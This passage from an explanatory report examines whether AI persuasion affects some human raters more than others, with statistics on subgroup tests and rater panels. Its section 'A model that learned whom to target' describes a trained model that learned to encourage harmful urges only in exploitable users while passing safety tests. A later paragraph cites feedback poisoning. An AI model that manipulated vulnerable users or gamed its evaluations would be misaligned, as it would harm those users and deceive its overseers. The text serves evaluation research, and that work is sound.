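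The conditions for such drift exist, since the workers who trained Anthropic's early assistant kept comparing answers from versions that had learned from the workers' earlier choices. To measure the effect on such workers, a developer could extend the randomized test from the previous section to three groups of raters over several months. The first group would judge a model that kept learning from that group's labels. The second would see the same answers as the first, but its labels would not affect training. The third would judge an unchanging model. As in the simpler test, all three groups would also rate a common set of answers, but they would now do so at intervals.

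If the first two groups drifted away from the third in the same way, the cause would be the answers they had read, regardless of whose labels had shaped those answers. If only the first group drifted, the cause would have to be its link to the training. For instance, its raters might have started judging differently because they knew their labels were changing the model. If all three groups drifted together, the likely causes would be fatigue, learning or instructions, and the developer would have a problem with the raters to fix but no evidence that the model had caused it.

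## Are some people much easier to persuade than others?

Some people change their views more than others after talking to an AI, but the large experiments haven't found a type of person who is far easier to persuade than everyone else. The clearest differences depend on people's initial views and how much they know about the subject. These comparisons use group averages, so they could miss a few very persuadable people spread across the groups.

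Suppose that a persuasive answer raises 5 percent of raters' opinion of it by 60 points and everyone else's by 1 point. The average shift is

0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.95 points,

which looks the same as a shift of about 4 points in everybody. But a uniform 4-point shift would change only close verdicts. In the uneven case, one rater in twenty could approve an answer that they would otherwise have firmly rejected.

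### People who start out opposed or uninformed

In the most persuasive *Levers* conversations, people who initially disagreed with the AI moved 26.1 points, compared with 15.9 for all participants. In an average conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opponents moved 15.2 points and all participants 9.4. Opponents moved about 1.6 times as far as the average participant in both cases, so the most persuasive methods seem to have increased the effect on everyone by a similar proportion, rather than exploited a weakness specific to opponents.

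Part of the difference probably comes from the scale, because opponents start lower and can move further without being more gullible. This is still a problem for evaluation, because raters who think poorly of an answer have the most room to move, and they are the ones an AI system would have to persuade to get a bad answer approved.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. That fits the larger effects that chatbots have had on unfamiliar questions. But knowledge doesn't divide people into two fixed groups, because it varies by subject, and a tax lawyer who is hard to fool about tax may be easy to fool about computer code.

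### Where AI's lead over humans is largest

In their 2026 comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues instead examined whether some people are especially responsive to AI rather than to human persuaders. They divided participants in 14 ways chosen in advance, using demographic, political and psychological traits, which produced 49 overlapping groups. The AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The other four results don't show that humans did as well as the AI, because a test can miss a real lead in a small group.

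Only two of the 14 traits, initial attitude and knowledge of the issue, significantly changed the size of the AI's lead. The AI led by 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (25th percentile) and by 3.7 points among those whose agreement was fairly high (75th percentile). The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to move. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

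We can't tell from these results who is easy to persuade, because the lead is the AI's effect minus the human persuaders' effect. Suppose an AI moves trusting people by 20 points and suspicious people by 8, while human persuaders move them by 14 and 2. The AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, so trust would appear to make no difference, even though the AI moves trusting people more than twice as far. The lead can also differ between groups that the AI persuades equally well. If an AI moves two groups by 12 points each, and humans move them by 4 and 9, the AI's lead is 8 points in the first group and 3 in the second.

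The other 12 traits could therefore have had large effects on persuasion without changing the AI's lead over human persuaders. Evaluators read an AI's answer, so the relevant measure is how far the AI moves them, not how much more persuasive it is than a person.

### Why subgroup findings are often wrong

Researchers who compare enough groups will find differences by chance. At the usual threshold, a test has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference where none exists. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

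1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51, or 51 percent.

Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. The method uses each test's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. With 14 tests, a single finding passes if its p-value is at most 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, instead of 0.05. Two findings both pass if the larger of their p-values is at most twice that, and so on. The results for initial attitude and knowledge had p-values below 0.001, so they passed easily.

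The same study has another example of why such corrections matter. Of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, which count the coached debaters twice, three were above the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant. Chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, so these three are no evidence that anyone was better.

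Comparing effects between groups also takes far more people than measuring the average effect. If researchers split a sample in half, each half gives a less precise estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. If the difference between the halves is as large as the average effect, detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect. A difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

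For a group that makes up only 5 percent of the sample, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about 21 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. But the susceptible raters in the example differ from the others by 59 points, about 15 times the average shift. An ordinary study could detect a difference that large if researchers had measured the trait that sets those raters apart. Otherwise, the susceptible raters' shifts would be averaged into the results of other groups.

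### Persuasion by telephone

A telephone experiment published in the journal *PNAS* illustrates how far different subgroup findings can be trusted. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, reports that about 4,300 Americans talked by phone with an AI that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers randomly gave the AI a male or female voice but kept its instructions the same. The voice made no overall difference to how persuasive the AI was.

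Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports that people changed their views more on defense spending than on aid to the poor, and that women were more open to changing their minds than men. The difference between women and men is only an association, because the researchers could randomize the AI's voice but not the listener's gender. Women may have differed from men in other ways, such as how strongly they held their views.

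The summary also reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. This finding needs more caution because dividing 4,300 people by voice, topic and side of the argument leaves only about 540 in each group. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes the result as exploratory and in need of further testing. It also says the calls lasted two to three minutes and moved people toward the AI's side on average, so AI persuasion isn't limited to text.

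### The case that groups move in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock, who co-wrote the studies of campaign advertisements and op-eds, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that groups usually differ little in how much they are persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this line of research as showing that new information shifts people's political attitudes in its direction, largely regardless of their starting beliefs or background.

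Suppose Democrats rate a policy at 70 and Republicans at 30, and a new fact raises both ratings by 5 points, to 75 and 35. Both groups were persuaded, but the gap between them is still 40 points, so it can look as if neither was. The rival theory, politically motivated reasoning, predicts that people will resist facts that threaten their own side. The advertising experiments fit Coppock's view better, because Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

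Hackenburg and colleagues think the *Levers* results also support the view that people don't vary greatly in what persuades them. If they did, giving a chatbot information about the person should have helped more than it did, which was just 0.4 points on average.

This is a good argument against the idea that everyone has a secret weak point that the right message can exploit, but a weaker one against the existence of a very persuadable minority. If any competent argument moved 5 percent of people by 60 points, tailoring it to them would add little. Groups could also move in parallel if each contained the same small minority. If 5 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans moved by 60 points and the rest by 1, both parties would shift by about 4 points on average.

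### Susceptible people, or susceptible moments?

To find such a minority, researchers have to look at individuals. In the first of the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, 16 percent of those who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more. If they all moved in the intended direction, they accounted for at least

0.16 × 40 = 6.4 points

of the average drop of 12.1, or more than half of it. So an average can indeed come largely from a minority. But these people may have moved because of the theory they had chosen or a particularly good reply from the chatbot. The experiment doesn't show that they would move as far on another subject.

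The boldest claim about susceptible people comes from *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed the Talk2AI data on 770 Italian adults. Each person had weekly conversations with one of four AI models about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, keeping the same model and topic throughout. After each conversation, they rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

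Most people's confidence in their initial arguments stayed high or changed only gradually from week to week. Reports of changed opinions varied more. People tended to report more change if they trusted AI more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed hard thinking more. The link with hard thinking makes sense if a chatbot persuades mainly by offering arguments, though it doesn't fit the idea that susceptible people are careless.

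This evidence does not justify the word "only" in the paper's title. Participants estimated how much they themselves had changed, and people who trust AI may simply be more willing to say that it influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating these answers as reports of feeling influenced rather than as a measure of lasting change.

The stability of people's convictions is also hard to interpret. Participants didn't rate their conviction until after the first conversation, so the ratings can't show what that conversation did. Everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't compare them with people who didn't. In the early rounds, the website offered participants ready-made replies that challenged the AI, such as asking whether it was sure, and these may have made them warier. Of the 2,545 people invited, 814 finished all four conversations, and people who disliked talking to a chatbot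 may have dropped out.

A computer model that used personality tests, a questionnaire about trust in AI and features of the conversations explained only 34 percent of the variation in how much change people reported. Its typical error was about 25 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that susceptibility is hard to predict and varies by degree, rather than splitting people into a few who can be persuaded and a majority who can't.

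A better test would be to try to persuade the same people on several unrelated subjects, leaving out some subjects at random for comparison. If the same people changed their views a lot each time, susceptibility would be a lasting trait, rather than something that depended more on the subject or the conversation, as it would be if different people changed each time.

### A model that learned whom to target

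A system optimized for feedback can learn to treat susceptible people differently if it can recognize them. In the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, this happened even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were exploitable. The users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful urge, such as wanting to use drugs or steal. Another AI model had written a background for each user. Users whose backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot gave better ratings when it encouraged the urge. Those whose backgrounds implied independence did not.

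The trained model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, learned to encourage the dependent users and give the others proper advice.

Some invented approval rates illustrate why training favors this. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary users approve of good advice and 10 percent approve of harmful encouragement. Among the exploitable 2 percent of users, 30 percent approve of good advice and 90 percent approve of harmful encouragement.

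| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages only exploitable users | 80.2% |

The model's ratings would fall sharply if it encouraged everyone, because most users have good judgment. It can still target susceptible users, because ordinary users never see the harmful answers and can't mark them down. A developer who watched only overall approval would see a rise of 1.2 points, which looks like a small improvement.

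Ordinary safety tests may miss the problem too. If a developer checked 50 conversations drawn at random from all users, the chance that none involved the exploitable 2 percent would be

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent.

Standard tests could miss manipulation every time because their prompts lack the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on tests of sycophancy and toxic language than they had before training. Adding safety examples to training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

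The model's task was easier in this experiment than it would be with real people, because the users' backgrounds contained deliberate clues about who was exploitable. Susceptibility could be predicted only modestly well from the Talk2AI data, which suggests that it is harder to detect in real people. However, a chatbot that has talked with someone for months may have more information about them than a questionnaire provides. The exploitable users also wanted to act on their urges from the start, so the model won their approval by encouraging them and didn't need to persuade them.

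Later work has examined other ways a minority can affect a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give incorrect information, which then harms people who gave no bad feedback. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

### One rater or a panel of five

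Developers can reduce the influence of unusual raters by having several people judge each answer and following the majority. Take the pool in which 5 percent of raters are highly susceptible, and suppose that these raters always choose the more persuasive answer, even when it is clearly worse. If everyone else chooses correctly, a panel of five gets the wrong result only when it contains at least three susceptible people. With independently chosen raters, the chance of that is

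10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 percent. With a panel of three, like the ones Nie and colleagues used at Meta, it is about 0.7 percent.

Feedback from single users has no such protection, because a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is the only judge of that conversation. Five percent of these verdicts would be wrong, about 43 times as many as with a panel of five. A chatbot can also look for clues about users in what they write. It has less chance to do so with paid raters who judge answers to other people's prompts, because nothing in the prompt describes the rater.

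The panel's protection weakens quickly when the vote is close. If some raters already prefer the worse answer for ordinary reasons, such as taste or a misreading, it takes fewer susceptible raters to form a majority.

| Raters who would choose the worse answer anyway | Susceptible raters needed among the rest | Chance of having them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.12% |
| 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1.4% |
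| 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 14.3% |

On close questions, majority voting can even magnify the effect. If ordinary raters choose the worse answer 40 percent of the time, adding the susceptible 5 percent to the pool raises the chance that any one rater chooses it to 43 percent. For a panel of five, the chance that the majority chooses it rises from about 32 to 37 percent. The panel is still right more often than a single rater, but the susceptible minority lowers its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 for a single rater.

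These figures are based on treating susceptibility as a trait of the person. If it depends more on the question, as the larger effects on unfamiliar subjects suggest, a panel helps much less. For example, if nearly every rater were open to a persuasive wrong answer on 5 percent of questions, panel members would make the same mistakes, and the majority would be wrong on about 5 percent of questions, just like a single rater. Developers could tell which problem they have by checking whether mistaken approvals come mostly from the same raters or the same kinds of question. They could replace a few unreliable raters, but questions that mislead nearly everyone would require more expert raters or better ways to check answers.
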